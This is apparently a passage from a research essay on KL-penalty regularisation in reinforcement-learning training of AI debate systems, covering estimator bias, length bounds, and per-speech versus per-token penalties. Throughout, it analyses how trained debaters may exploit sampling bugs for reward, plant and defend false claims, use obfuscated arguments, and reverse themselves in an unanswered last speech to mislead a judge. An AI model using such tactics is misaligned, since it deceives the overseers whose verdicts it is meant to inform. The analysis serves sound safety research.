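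### When extra tokens earn a bonus

K1 has a non-negative average only if the debater samples tokens from the same probabilities that the code uses to compute the log-ratio. Many text generators sample from different probabilities. Top-k sampling, for example, draws only from the k most probable tokens at each step.

Suppose the reference model gives a word a probability of 90%, and the debater learns to lower this to 50% and spread the rest over many unlikely words. If k = 1, the generator still writes the same word every time, but the code records a log-ratio of ln(0.5/0.9), or −0.59 nats. At β = 0.05, this adds 0.03 to the reward when the penalty should have subtracted something. About 34 such tokens add as much as a guaranteed win. Because the debater can get this bonus at every token, it gains by writing longer arguments, however the judge rules.

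Hugging Face's *Training FAQ*, which accompanies a popular library for this kind of training, warns that a model may find this error much easier to exploit than the task itself. A minimum length can cause the same problem, because the generator ignores the end-of-text marker until the text is long enough. If the debater puts 90% of its probability on stopping and the reference model puts almost none there, the debater gives each forced token about a tenth of the probability that the reference model does, and the code records −2.3 nats. The FAQ describes this case the wrong way round, with a low probability of stopping. A forum post, *Negative KL-divergence RLHF implementation*, correctly describes a high probability of stopping as what makes the estimate negative. It adds that padding added to finished texts in a batch can have a similar effect. Unlike the top-k bonus, the bonus from a minimum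 length ends once the speech reaches the minimum.

Hugging Face recommends switching off top-k sampling, nucleus sampling (which keeps the most probable tokens up to a set total probability) and the minimum length. A better estimator would also remove the bonus. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) replaces the log-ratio of the sampled token with the exact KL divergence over all possible next tokens at that position. That divergence cannot be negative, however the generator picks its tokens.

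### How far the penalty limits growth

If judges favour long answers, a debater has a reason to lengthen its speeches, and the KL penalty limits how far it can go. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, gives a bound for any quantity whose tails, under the reference model, are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Training can raise the average of that quantity by at most

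√(2σ² · KL(π‖ρ)).

The paper applies this bound to reward, but it holds equally for length. If the reference model's speech lengths are roughly normal with a standard deviation of 100 tokens, a divergence of 2 nats allows the average length to increase by at most √(2 · 100² · 2), or 200 tokens. If the distribution is exactly normal, a debater reaches this limit by shifting the whole distribution up by 200 tokens and changing nothing else. The same 200-token limit applies to shortening the average speech.

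The limit still leaves room for longer speeches. At β = 0.05, a KL divergence of 2 nats reduces the reward by 0.10. If every 100 extra tokens raised the expected win reward by 0.1, the best policy would lengthen its speech by the full 200 tokens, gaining 0.20 in win reward and losing 0.10 to the penalty. Hugging Face advises keeping the KL divergence between 0 and 10, and 10 nats would allow up to 447 extra tokens.

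The bound for several speeches depends on whether their lengths vary together. If they vary independently, the standard deviation of the total length grows with the square root of the number of speeches. A total KL of 2 nats then allows 400 extra tokens over four speeches (100 each) or 800 over sixteen (50 each). But the reference model's opening speech may set a terse or wordy style that continues through the debate. The same 2 nats then allow 200 extra tokens in every speech, because the debater diverges from the reference model only in the initial choice of style.

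The normal approximation can also fail badly. Suppose the reference model writes 200 tokens 98% of the time and 2,000 tokens the other 2%. With 2 nats, the debater can write the long speech 67% of the time, which raises the average by about 1,170 tokens. The inequality that Chen, Guo and colleagues use covers such cases. For any η > 0,

E_π[L] ≤ (1/η) · ln E_ρ[exp(ηL)] + KL(π‖ρ)/η.

If lengths are normally distributed, the best η gives the square-root bound again. When the reference model occasionally writes very long speeches, the first term is larger and the penalty limits length much less.

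### Lengths in training without debate

The main early test of how a KL penalty affects length predates today's reasoning models. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) used PPO to train a 7-billion-parameter model on three tasks: general question answering (WebGPT), technical question answering (Stack) and conversation (RLCD). A second model, trained on preference data, scored each response. The researchers subtracted the KL penalty from this score, so stopping early could raise the total reward. To test whether a stronger penalty would control length, they tripled the coefficient from 0.04 to 0.12. Larger values interfered with learning.

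| Average tokens per response | Starting model | Coefficient 0.04 | Coefficient 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 | 230 | 120 |
| Stack | 203 | 257 | 250 |
| RLCD | 59 | 94 | 97 |

The stronger penalty removed most of the growth in length on WebGPT and almost none on the other two tasks, and responses were longer than the starting model's in every case. Simulated human raters preferred responses trained with it to those from standard training only 43% to 45% of the time. These lengths fit the covariance formula, because scores rose with length on all three tasks (correlations between 0.55 and 0.72).

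Singhal and colleagues also replaced the learned scores with a reward for coming close to a target length. On WebGPT the target was 156 tokens, and the trained model averaged 118 with the KL penalty and 167 without it. On RLCD the target was 120, and the averages were 98 and 163. In both tasks the penalty kept the average length between the starting model's average and the target. A direct penalty on length could have pushed it below the starting model's average. On Stack, where the starting model was already close to the length limit, the KL penalty made almost no difference.

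More recent work has found that a KL penalty in the loss also restrains length. *MT-R1-Zero* (2025) used GRPO to train models to translate. When the KL term was removed, responses first became shorter, then fluctuated and trended upwards. GRPO's penalty doesn't reward stopping early, so the pull towards the reference model's stopping habits may be enough to restrain growth. Much of the improvement in translation came before the responses lengthened, so the extra length did not produce that improvement.

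In the *ARES* experiments, responses shortened most during training when Chen, Guo and colleagues combined a KL penalty with a reward that discouraged long deliberation on easy problems and encouraged it on hard ones. The final model's average response fell from 332 to 279 tokens on a set of school mathematics problems but rose from about 17,900 to 22,600 on a mathematics olympiad qualifier. They averaged the penalty over the response and relaxed it where the model was uncertain, so these results are weak evidence about a summed penalty. The results do show that responses can grow under a KL penalty when the reward encourages length.

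Developers who want shorter responses now usually penalise length directly. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota, 2026) compared several length penalties on mathematics and programming, using a training recipe with no KL penalty. Accuracy often peaked at an intermediate length. For one 4-billion-parameter model, training with the best length penalty gave 24.7% accuracy on the 2024 edition of the same olympiad qualifier with about 6,600 tokens per response, while training without a length penalty gave 19.5% with more than 12,000. A separate length penalty lets a developer shorten speeches without raising β. A higher β would also make it harder for a debater to learn a winning rebuttal that its reference model rarely writes.

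## Where in a debate a dishonest move costs least

A false claim is cheapest in the last speech of a debate, because the debater never has to defend it. For an earlier claim, the debater pays for making it and then, as in the example with twelve extra challenges, for each defence that the reference model might not have offered. If the reference model makes the claim with probability p and defends it against successive challenges with probabilities d₁, d₂ and so on, a debater that always makes and always defends the claim pays

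β · [ln(1/p) + ln(1/d₁) + ln(1/d₂) + …].

The terms after the first are the penalties for defending the claim. At β = 0.05, a defence that the reference model would offer 99% of the time adds 0.0005 to the total. A defence that it would offer 37% of the time adds 0.05, and five of those add more than the 0.23 from a claim with p = 1%.

The total KL penalty for defending a dishonest claim can also level off, because the reference model's probability of each reply depends on the whole transcript. After three replies that refuse to concede, it is more likely to produce a fourth. Suppose the reference model has a 5% chance of behaving throughout a debate like an arguer who never concedes, and a 95% chance of behaving like one who concedes half of all challenges. The chance that it defends a claim ten times in a row is 5.1%, so ten defences add 3.0 nats to the penalty. Further defences would add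 almost nothing, because the chance never falls below 5% and the total therefore can't exceed ln 20, also about 3.0 nats. If the model always behaved like the second arguer, ten defences would add 6.9 nats.

### Working backwards from the verdict

The backward calculation mentioned earlier can be written out speech by speech. Let h be the transcript so far and V(h) the most that the debater can expect from there, counting its win reward minus the penalties still to come. After the last speech, V is the win reward. When the opponent is about to speak, V is the plain average over the opponent's possible speeches z, with σ for the opponent's fixed policy:

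V(h) = Σ σ(z | h) · V(h, z).

When the debater is about to speak, V is

V(h) = β · ln Σ ρ(y | h) · exp[V(h, y)/β],

and the best policy chooses the speech y with probability

π*(y | h) = ρ(y | h) · exp([V(h, y) − V(h)]/β).

With only one speech, this is the optimum from the previous section.

Suppose B opens the train debate with its false claim about the summer timetable, which its reference model would do 1% of the time. A challenges the claim before each of B's three remaining speeches. Each time, B's reference model defends it with probability e⁻¹ (about 37%) and otherwise concedes, so it defends the claim through all three speeches with probability e⁻³ (about 5%). Compared with a debate in which B never makes the claim, a successful defence adds 0.1 to B's win reward and a concession subtracts 0.5. The values below use β = 0.05.

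| Point in the debate | Value to B, compared with never making the claim |
|---|---|
| After all three defences | 0.10 |
| Before the third defence | 0.05 |
| Before the second defence | 0.00 |
| Before the first defence | −0.05 |

Each defence still to come lowers the claim's value by 0.05, the penalty for one nat. At the opening, training reduces the odds of making the claim by a factor of e, and B makes it about 0.4% of the time. In an unanswered last speech, where the same claim adds 0.2, B makes it 36% of the time, as calculated earlier. The odds are therefore e⁵, or about 148, times higher in the last speech than at the opening. The smaller gain at the opening accounts for a factor of e², and the later defences account for e³.

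The possible loss of 0.5 hardly affects the values in the table, because B can avoid it by defending the claim and losing 0.05 instead. B has no such defense against a damaging reply when A speaks last. Suppose A speaks last and has a 20% chance of finding a refutation, which would lose B 0.5. If A finds none, the claim gains B 0.2. The plain average is 0.8 · 0.2 − 0.2 · 0.5 = 0.06, and B makes the claim 3% of the time instead of 36%. B has no speeches left and so no upkeep, which means the whole drop comes from A's chance to reply.

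The penalty also affects what B does after a false opening. The reference model opens with the false claim in 1% of debates and retracts it in 95% of those, so the claim stands at the end of 0.05% of debates. The trained debater opens with it in 0.37% of debates but, with 0.5 at stake, almost never retracts it. Training therefore makes false openings rarer but makes false claims that stand until the verdict about seven times as common. A developer who counted only the openings would conclude that training had made the debater more honest.

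If the judge did not penalize concessions, B would open with the claim in 1.3% of debates and retract it in most of them. The claim would still stand at the end of 0.37% of debates, the same share as with a penalty.

### What trained debaters did with the last word

Researchers who trained debaters on competition mathematics in 2026 saw a critic exploit having the last speech. A proposer solved a problem, a critic responded, the proposer replied, and the critic closed. Both debaters were copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct, and the judge was the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. Each text a debater wrote, including its private reasoning, was limited to 768 tokens.

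The proposer became more accurate on problems outside the training set during training. Its final accuracy was between that of a model trained against the same judge with no opponent and that of a model trained on the known answers. But after the first 50 training steps, the judge's verdicts became much less reliable because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic would agree in its first speech that the solution appeared correct, then declare it wrong in strong, emotive language in its last. Similar behaviour developed more slowly when the researchers used a copy of the debaters' own model as the judge.

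These results come from one random seed per protocol. The researchers attributed them to the game's design, in which the critic gained only by persuading the judge that the solution was wrong and always spoke last. They describe a standard policy-gradient method and mention no KL penalty. The results are therefore evidence that debaters exploit an unanswered last speech, but they don't show how a KL penalty affects debaters.

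A calculation with assumed numbers suggests that a summed penalty would have discouraged this trick more than a steady attack. Suppose the reference critic calls a correct solution correct 90% of the time and then reverses itself in 1% of those cases. A critic that always agrees first and then reverses incurs a penalty of 4.7 nats, or 0.24 in reward at β = 0.05. Suppose also that the reference critic attacks correct solutions from the start 10% of the time and keeps up the attack in 80% of those cases. A critic that always attacks steadily then incurs 2.5 nats, or 0.13. To make up the difference, the reversal would have to add about 0.11 more to the critic's win reward than the steady attack does.

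In the experiments by Kenton and colleagues, the debater defending the original answer gave the last of three speeches. Its opening was much the same as in two-speech debates, but in its rebuttal it turned to bold type, capital letters and accusations against its opponent. Even so, with a deliberately weakened judge, verdicts became more reliable and more accurate with each added speech, from one to three. With the standard judge, early tests found no advantage for the third speech. An extra speech can therefore improve a debate even when the last speaker abuses it, though the gain seems to depend on how much room the judge has for improvement.

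### Arguments that oblige a long reply

A dishonest debater can also shift the burden to its opponent. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes how human debaters did this with obfuscated arguments, which are long and contain only a few wrong steps that neither debater can locate. Both debaters know that the conclusion is false, but the honest one can say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

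Barnes and Christiano's simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number whose factors were unknown when they wrote. The honest debater cites a test showing that the number has smaller factors, and proves that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that no factor lies below X and none lies above it. One of these claims must be false, but an honest debater who could always tell which one could factor the number by repeatedly halving the search range. Barnes and Christiano do not think this example would defeat a real debate, because the judge could learn that factoring is much harder than testing. They were more worried about physics questions, for which they could build obfuscated arguments that looked just like honest ones.

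The dishonest debater picks a sub-claim that is probably true if the debater's answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if that answer is wrong. The sub-claim must sound like something an honest debater would say, and it must help the dishonest answer if the judge accepts it. By repeating this move many times, the debater collects enough false but plausible assumptions to support almost any conclusion.

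A reference model readily writes claims that sound like an honest debater's. If it would write a dishonest debater's sub-claims anyway, an argument with fifty of them incurs little more KL penalty than the false answer they support. The honest debater has to check them. If its reference model handles each step correctly 90% of the time, getting all fifty right takes 5.3 nats of KL divergence, which is a penalty of 0.26 at β = 0.05. Unless a complete check raises its chance of winning by more than that, the honest debater does better to leave some steps unchecked.

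True details can also add more to the penalty than invented ones. Suppose A refutes B's timetable by giving the real start date, and A's reference model assigns equal probability to a hundred dates. Giving the correct date then adds 4.6 nats to A's penalty. B can sample a date from its own reference model, so the date adds nothing beyond the penalty for inventing a timetable. The difference disappears if A's prompt includes the real timetable, because A's reference model then has the date in its context too.

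Lowering β would make the long check worth making, but it would not help with a flaw that neither debater can find. The KL divergence does not measure how much computation the debater needs to work out what to say.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* proposes a protocol for that case. A prover, Alice, divides her argument into sub-claims, and an estimator, Bob, gives each a probability. Alice must then pick a probability and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that sub-claim. If neither can locate the flaw in an obfuscated argument, Bob assigns low probabilities and Alice cannot show that any is unreasonable. An honest Bob can do this with computation comparable to Alice's.

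The protocol also rejects some correct arguments. Alice's argument must be stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of its sub-claims do not overturn the conclusion. If she can't find a stable argument for a true answer, she loses. An earlier version of the paper defined stability using conditional probabilities, which left an error in the main theorem. The July 2026 version corrects the error by using the overall probability of each sub-claim instead. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) tested the first implementation with reinforcement learning on long reading tasks with checkable answers. The implementation ran into misaligned incentives even though Guan and Hou had matched the rewards to the theory.

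The proof does not account for a KL penalty, which could matter for Bob. His reference model might be overconfident and give a suitably low probability only half the time. If it chooses each of fifty numbers independently, giving suitably low probabilities throughout adds 35 nats of KL, a penalty far larger than any verdict is worth. If one low probability leads the reference model to keep giving low ones, the whole list could add less than one nat. As with upkeep, the penalty depends on how strongly the reference model continues a pattern.

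### Whether length costs liars or honest debaters more

Extra length should favour honesty if lies are easier to refute than to maintain, as Irving and colleagues hoped, because each further speech gives the opponent another chance to find a contradiction. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe debates from 2019 that show how a human debater can escape this pressure. In one, about an iceberg with a large air bubble inside, the dishonest debater argued that the iceberg's displacement increases when the air escapes, so water spills over the side of the tub. Displacement increases if "the iceberg" means only the ice, but the conclusion about spilling follows only if it means the ice and the air together. Whichever step the honest debater attacked, the dishonest one adopted the meaning that supported it.

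Their remedy was cross-examination, in which the honest debater can question a copy of its opponent from earlier in the debate. The copy has not seen the later challenge, so it cannot tailor its answer to it. The dishonest debater must either settle on one meaning from the start, which exposes the flaw, or give inconsistent answers that the honest debater can show to the judge. For a trained debater, cross-examination would increase the KL penalty for maintaining a claim whose meaning shifts. A debater that keeps to the ordinary meaning of its words would incur little extra penalty, because its reference model would usually give the same answer.

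In the same debates, the limit of 250 characters per argument also worked against the honest debater, who often could not explain the double meaning clearly enough. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* makes the related point that an AI debater's argument can be short in a form another AI can check, yet far too long to write out in a form a person can check. An honest debater may therefore need a long argument to defend an answer it reached through a short one.

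Barnes and colleagues describe a counting problem in which a lie becomes easier to maintain as the debate goes on. The debaters can count exactly over small intervals but have to estimate over large ones. A dishonest debater who has overstated a total estimates the count in each half of the interval and divides the discrepancy evenly between them. The amount it has to add halves with each split, and by the time the interval is small enough to check, the claimed count is probably correct. A reference model that makes its figures add up would make the same adjustments, so maintaining the lie adds almost nothing to the KL penalty. In the earlier prime-counting example, by contrast, the honest Alice incurred a penalty of 10.5 nats for giving the correct count in every speech.

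Suppose that in each exchange, a dishonest debater defends a lie once and an honest debater takes one careful step. Let d be the probability that the reference model defends the lie when challenged, and a the probability that it takes the careful step correctly. Each exchange then adds ln(1/d) nats to the dishonest debater's KL penalty and ln(1/a) nats to the honest debater's. Extra length therefore penalizes the dishonest debater more than the honest one when d is smaller than a, and less when d is larger.

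| Reference model | Liar's cost, 20 exchanges | Honest cost, 20 exchanges | Liar's cost, 100 exchanges | Honest cost, 100 exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Often retracts lies, careful (d = 0.50, a = 0.98) | 18.5 nats | 0.4 nats | 73.9 nats | 2.0 nats |
| Rarely retracts lies, less careful (d = 0.95, a = 0.90) | 5.6 nats | 2.1 nats | 9.7 nats | 10.5 nats |

These totals include a penalty of 4.6 nats for starting a lie that the reference model would start 1% of the time. In the second row, that initial penalty keeps the lie's total higher for about 85 exchanges, after which honest play has the higher total. A reference model may well have a high d if it was fine-tuned, like that of Arnesen and colleagues, on transcripts in which one side always defends a wrong answer. One tuned to be truthful probably has a lower d. A developer could estimate both numbers before training by giving the reference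 model unfinished debates and counting how often it retracts a planted lie and how often it handles a step correctly.

The figures cover only the penalty, but length also affects the verdict. Arcadia Alignment tested this on 28 questions, using its best-of-many sampling with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the debater. The calculation works from the last speech back to the first, much like the recursion above. Selecting proposals that the judge favored made answers to programming problems less accurate, and adding a critic removed this effect. A rebuttal raised accuracy further on programming problems and visual puzzles but lowered it on formal mathematical proofs.

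To check whether the extra text alone explained the gains, the researchers gave a proposer without an opponent as many thinking tokens as the longest critique and rebuttal combined. Debate still did better on the programming problems and puzzles, but the extra thinking did better on the proofs. The researchers also noticed that length can hurt an honest critic. Because the critic had no private reasoning, it often announced several flaws and withdrew them before reaching a real one, and by then the judge had little reason to believe it. Their method chooses among speeches that the model already writes fairly often, so it cannot show whether training would find much rarer lies.

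The judge must also be able to follow the argument that exposes a lie. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found that, in code, logic and mathematics, debate beat consultancy, where one model argues with no opponent, when the judge was above a certain level of ability. If the judge is too weak, a challenge may add to the work of maintaining the lie without reducing its chance of success.

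### Reference models in unfamiliar debates

Late speeches in a very long debate may be unlike anything in the reference model's training data. Cohen and colleagues argue that a KL penalty gives the least protection in such situations. In their theory, the reference model is an ideal Bayesian imitator that weights every computable hypothesis about how people behave by its simplicity and its fit to past behaviour. When something happens for the first time, past behaviour does not determine how people would respond, so the imitator gives some probability to actions they would never take.

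The proof pairs each hypothesis with a twin that makes the same predictions until some new event, then switches to a policy that earns nearly the highest possible reward. The two can't be distinguished using data from before the event, so the twins keep their initial share of the probability. If describing the event, the reward and the required level of reward takes Δ extra bits of program, that share is at least 2^(−Δ). A trained model can therefore switch to the high-reward policy while adding at most Δ bits of KL divergence in total, even if it follows that policy for a million steps. More training data affects the bound only indirectly, by making simple new events rarer, which happens extremely slowly.

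A debater defending a false claim switches policy in the opening, and continuing with that policy afterwards adds almost no KL penalty. The theorem concerns an idealised imitator that nobody can build, so Cohen and colleagues also ran the teacher experiment described earlier. For the longer chats, they continued training at 512 tokens, twice the original length. Mixtral, an open language model, served as both the reference model and the student.

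The lower of Cohen and colleagues' two KL limits, ten nats, corresponds to a probability of about one in 22,000. They doubt that a teacher would repeatedly say nothing in reply to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you" in even one in 22,000 real conversations. If they are right, the trained teacher stayed within ten nats of the reference model but moved more than ten nats from the human behaviour that model was meant to imitate. When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it judged the untrained model the better teacher in 85% of pairs against the 10-nat version and 89% against the 20-nat version.

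An earlier attempt used a fixed penalty per nat, like the summed penalty in debate training. The penalty was either too weak to restrain the teacher once it had found a rewarding strategy or so strong that the teacher never learned anything. This problem may be smaller in debate, where one verdict limits the reward.

Under a limit on total KL divergence, a debater can imitate the reference model for most of the transcript and then use all the permitted divergence in one late departure. Waiting gives no such advantage under a summed penalty, because each nat lowers the debater's reward by β whenever it occurs. A late lie can still be attractive under the summed penalty because the opponent can't reply, the debater doesn't have to maintain the lie in later turns, and the reference model may be uncertain at that point.

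That uncertainty could have a large effect. If B's reference model would make the false timetable claim 1% of the time in a familiar fourth speech but 10% of the time in an unfamiliar twentieth, the best policy makes it 36% of the time in the fourth and 86% in the twentieth, with the same gain of 0.2 and the same β. The same effect applies to unusual honest moves. If the reference model would rarely concede in a fourth speech but might in a twentieth, a debater can learn to concede in the twentieth with a smaller KL penalty, provided that the judge rewards it.

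Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious reference model, though they know of no practical way to build it. It would give each action the lowest probability that any of its leading hypotheses assigns to it, and give the remaining probability to asking a person for help. The KL penalty for any departure from the trusted human's behaviour would then be at least as large as one measured against that person directly. In debate, this model would also increase the penalty for a correct rebuttal that any leading hypothesis gave a low probability, and a debater would need some way to ask for help before the judge gives a verdict.

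## Regularising whole speeches instead of tokens

Some training methods treat a whole speech as one action, which may seem natural for debate because opponents and judges respond to speeches. A debater that writes four speeches of 100 tokens then makes four choices among all possible speeches, instead of 400 choices from a vocabulary of perhaps 100,000 tokens. Changing the unit doesn't affect the KL penalty or the best policy unless the developer also divides by length.

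By the chain rule, the KL divergence of a speech equals the expected sum of its per-token KL divergences, so the total is the same whether it is summed over speeches or tokens. The emphatic style from the earlier example adds 8 nats whether the developer counts four speeches at 2 nats each or 400 tokens at 0.02 nats each.

The best policy is also the same whether the penalty applies to tokens or to whole speeches. Each token's log-ratio is the change in value it brings, divided by β. When these are summed over a speech, the intermediate values cancel, leaving the log-ratio for choosing the whole speech at once. Lang and colleagues make the connection in the other direction, since their theory of whole turns also covers single tokens if each token counts as a turn that gets no reply.

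### Who pays for later speeches

The unit does matter in the training code, which must account for how an early choice affects later penalties. A separate KL loss for each token omits that token's effect on the penalties for later tokens, as *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) also derives. A developer can make the same mistake with speeches by giving each one a separate KL loss that omits its effect on the penalties for later speeches.

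Such a mistake could make training encourage a lie that it would otherwise discourage. In the earlier example of a false opening that B has to defend three times, training with the full penalty reduces how often B makes the claim from 1% to 0.4%. If training ignored the penalties for the later defences, the opening would seem to be worth the full 0.1 it can add to B's win reward, and B would make the claim 7% of the time.

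### One KL term per turn

Lang and colleagues avoid this error in their method, multi-turn preference optimisation. A model talks to an outside party, and a preference model compares two finished conversations. With β for their penalty coefficient, the value of a position h is

V(h) = E[P(the finished conversation beats one by π′) − β · Σ KL(h′)],

where π′ is the policy for comparison, KL(h′) is the divergence of the model's turn at position h′, and the sum covers the current turn and all the model's later ones. The conversations by π′ start from the beginning instead of from h. The value therefore measures how a conversation that passes through h would compare with everything π′ might produce, including conversations that never reach h. Because V subtracts the penalties for later turns, training counts them against the early turn that makes them necessary.

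Each update multiplies three factors and rescales the result:

π_new(y | h) ∝ ρ(y | h)^(βη) · π(y | h)^(1−βη) · exp[η · Q(h, y)].

Here η is the step size and Q(h, y) is the value of choosing y at h. The first two factors mix the reference model with the current policy, and the third gives more weight to replies with a higher value. Once the policy stops changing, the formula reduces to a rescaled ρ · exp(Q/β), the same form as the best policy for a debater.

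Lang and colleagues prove that these updates converge to the only Nash equilibrium of the penalised game, where both sides use the same policy. That policy's total KL divergence from the reference model is at most 1/(2β), however many turns the conversation has. The same limit applies to equally matched debaters. The researchers tried values of the penalty coefficient β from 0.0025 to 0.1, which give limits from 200 nats down to 5.

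The proof of a single equilibrium does not carry over to debate, because it relies on the zero-sum objective described earlier, in which each side gets a bonus for the other's penalty. This bonus is harmless in the paper's game, where the two policies hold separate conversations, but not in debate, where they share a transcript.

The number of turns does affect how fast the proof guarantees convergence. After t updates, the KL divergence between the equilibrium and the current policy is at most

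32 · H · M² / [β² · (t + 1)],

where H is the number of turns and M is a bound on the size of Q. If M stays at 1, doubling the number of turns doubles the updates needed for the same guarantee. If M grows in proportion to H, as it may, the number of updates grows eightfold. Counting each token as a turn would make H a hundred times larger for 100-token speeches, without making M any smaller in general. On paper, then, whole speeches have the better guarantee. In practice nobody can compute the exact update for them, because it needs a value for every possible speech.

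For their experiments, Lang and colleagues approximated the update with a second network that estimates one value per turn. This choice affects how much later results influence the credit given to earlier steps. Their training gave an unexpected result k steps later a weight of 0.95ᵏ and relied on the estimated values for the rest, so a result three turns later has a weight of 86%. If each step were a token, the weight would fall to 0.6% after 100 tokens, and the credit given to the early part of a speech would depend almost entirely on the accuracy of the estimated values.

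The main experiment trained a teacher to explain a topic to a student. Gemini wrote sample conversations of roughly 10 to 15 turns, and the researchers fine-tuned small T5 language models on them to play both parts. One baseline used standard reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) on ratings of single replies, with an AI model in place of the human raters. A second version of RLHF learned from comparisons of whole conversations. Gemini Ultra then chose the better of two conversations.

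| Share of comparisons won | 770-million-parameter models | 3-billion-parameter models |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-conversation RLHF against single-reply RLHF | 54.8% | 82.0% |
| Preference optimisation against single-reply RLHF | 72.3% | 95.1% |
| Preference optimisation against whole-conversation RLHF | 71.2% | 86.1% |

The table shows a variant of preference optimisation that compares the model with a mixture of itself and the reference model. In a second task, selling a car, the basic method received only preferences between conversations but did about as well as training directly on the sale price (57.1 against 58.4).

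These results favour feedback on whole conversations, but they show little about the effect of the KL penalty's unit, which the researchers did not vary separately. Another baseline rated each reply by continuing the conversation to its end. With a smaller model as judge, the whole-conversation methods still won 59% to 63% of comparisons against the RLHF version of this baseline. The researchers suggest that such ratings become biased as the policy changes. Debate developers who rated speeches one at a time might have the same problem, whatever KL penalty they used.

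### Noise in the estimates

The unit also affects how noisy the gradient is. The simplest whole-speech formula in Tang and Munos multiplies the total log-ratio by the sum of all the token gradients. For a debater that writes 400 tokens, this gives 160,000 products. Many pair a token's gradient with the log-ratio of an earlier token, which the later token cannot have affected. These products average to zero and only add noise. Dropping those whose log-ratio comes from an earlier speech leaves 100,000 products, while dropping all those whose log-ratio comes from an earlier token leaves 80,200. The average gradient is the same in all three cases.

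A compensating advantage of using whole speeches is that, if the debater writes several at the same point, the code can reduce noise by subtracting the average log-ratio of the other speeches from each speech's own. Tang and Munos say that a useful correction of this kind is hard to compute for single tokens.

Exact calculation, however, works only at the level of tokens. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* shows that the sum of exact next-token KL values along a sampled text varies less than the sampled log-ratio. If the emphatic style adds exactly 0.02 nats at every position, this sum is 2 nats for every 100-token speech. The log-ratio of the whole speech also averages 2 nats, but has a standard deviation of about 2.

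Assigning the reward to smaller units is not always better. In *S2T-RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that one noisy score for a whole response cannot show precisely how much credit each token deserves. Their method replaces each sentence with variants, measures how the score changes, and divides the score among the sentences before dividing it among tokens. The KL penalty in their objective still covers the whole response. A debate verdict is also a single noisy score, so a developer could assign the reward by sentence and still calculate the penalty by token.

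### Preference pairs of speeches

In 2024, Arnesen and colleagues regularised whole speeches in their debate training. Two copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model argued about a short story. The judge, a fine-tuned GPT-4 Turbo, could read only the passages the debaters quoted. Each debater gave an opening speech without seeing the other's, and then both replied. The starting model's training data included GPT-4 speeches, each the best of 32 samples, so the model began with a persuasive style.

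To collect training data, the researchers had one debater write two alternative speeches at each turn. Each debate produced two openings with two possible replies each, giving four transcripts and three pairs of speeches. A reply's score was the judge's confidence in that debater's answer, and an opening's score was the average over its two transcripts. Each of two training rounds added 7,512 pairs.

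The training method was a variant of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts a model until its preferences between texts match a target. Suppose speeches y₀ and y₁ have scores C₀ and C₁, and let r₀ and r₁ be their log-ratios, ln[π(y)/ρ(y)], for the whole speech. Apart from a small extra term, the loss is lowest when

β · (r₀ − r₁) = γ · (C₀ − C₁),

where γ is a scale for the reward. Arnesen and colleagues used β = 0.5 and γ = 7. If one speech raises the judge's confidence by 0.2 more than the other, the training target is a log-ratio gap of 7 · 0.2 / 0.5, or 2.8 nats. The gap is the same for speeches of any length. It averages 0.028 nats per token over 100 tokens and 0.007 over 400. Some preference losses divide each log-ratio by the length of the text, and under those losses the total gap would grow with length.

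The formula also shows that β = 0.5 is a weaker penalty than it looks. A full unit of judge confidence corresponds to 14 nats. In the usual objective, which gives the reward a weight of 1, the equivalent coefficient is therefore 1/14, or about 0.07.

The main loss doesn't require the better speech to become more likely. The model could reach the same 2.8 nats by lowering the better speech's log-ratio by 1 and the worse speech's by 3.8. The small extra term counteracts this by rewarding a higher probability for the better speech.

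This method also differs from the summed penalty in that it scores an opening by the judge's expected confidence alone, subtracting nothing for the KL divergence of the reply that follows. Training on these scores therefore has the same fault as the version that made B's false opening more common. The effect was probably small here, because only one speech followed each opening, but it could be much larger in a debate of twenty speeches.

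Training raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points (p < 10⁻⁶) and the debater's win rate against other versions of itself from 31% to 67%. The trained debater also quoted almost twice as many words from the story as the starting model did. But judges were just as accurate when separately trained debaters gave only one speech each, so the replies seem to have added little to accuracy.

The trained debaters still repeated themselves. In a sample debate about how often two characters meet, one debater writes "The correct answer is 'Twice'" three times in its second speech, between near-identical complaints about its opponent's reading. The starting model was at least as repetitive on the same question. A KL penalty is a poor remedy for such repetition, because a model that already tends to loop will give a repeated sentence a high probability, so repeating it adds almost nothing to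 the speech's log-ratio.

### Clipping whole speeches

Training code often uses the same debates for several updates. By the later updates, the debater differs from the version that wrote the speeches, so the code weights each token by the ratio of its new probability to its old one, and clips this ratio. When training is making a speech more likely, a token stops contributing to the update once its ratio passes a limit such as 1.2. The ratio compares the debater with its recent version, while the KL penalty compares it with the reference model. Clipping therefore limits the size of each step, but many small steps can still take the debater far from the reference model.

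Several recent methods use one ratio for a whole turn. The exact ratio would be the product of the token ratios, but that product is very noisy. If the log of each token's ratio varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.1, the product is typically off by a factor of 2.7 over 100 tokens and 7.4 over 400. Shah and colleagues point out that practical code avoids this noise by weighting the KL penalty with token ratios, or by leaving the ratios out.

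The turn-level methods average the token ratios instead. *A2TGPO* (Chen, Zong and colleagues, 2026) and *Stabilizing Off-Policy Training for Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Turn-Level Importance Sampling* (2025) use the geometric mean over a turn. *EPIC* (2026) describes group sequence policy optimisation (GSPO) as taking the geometric mean over the full response. *Training Language Models to Cooperate with Inference-Time Controllers* (2026) adopts the arithmetic mean from an earlier method called ReMA, on the grounds that clipping each token separately can encourage excessively long turns.

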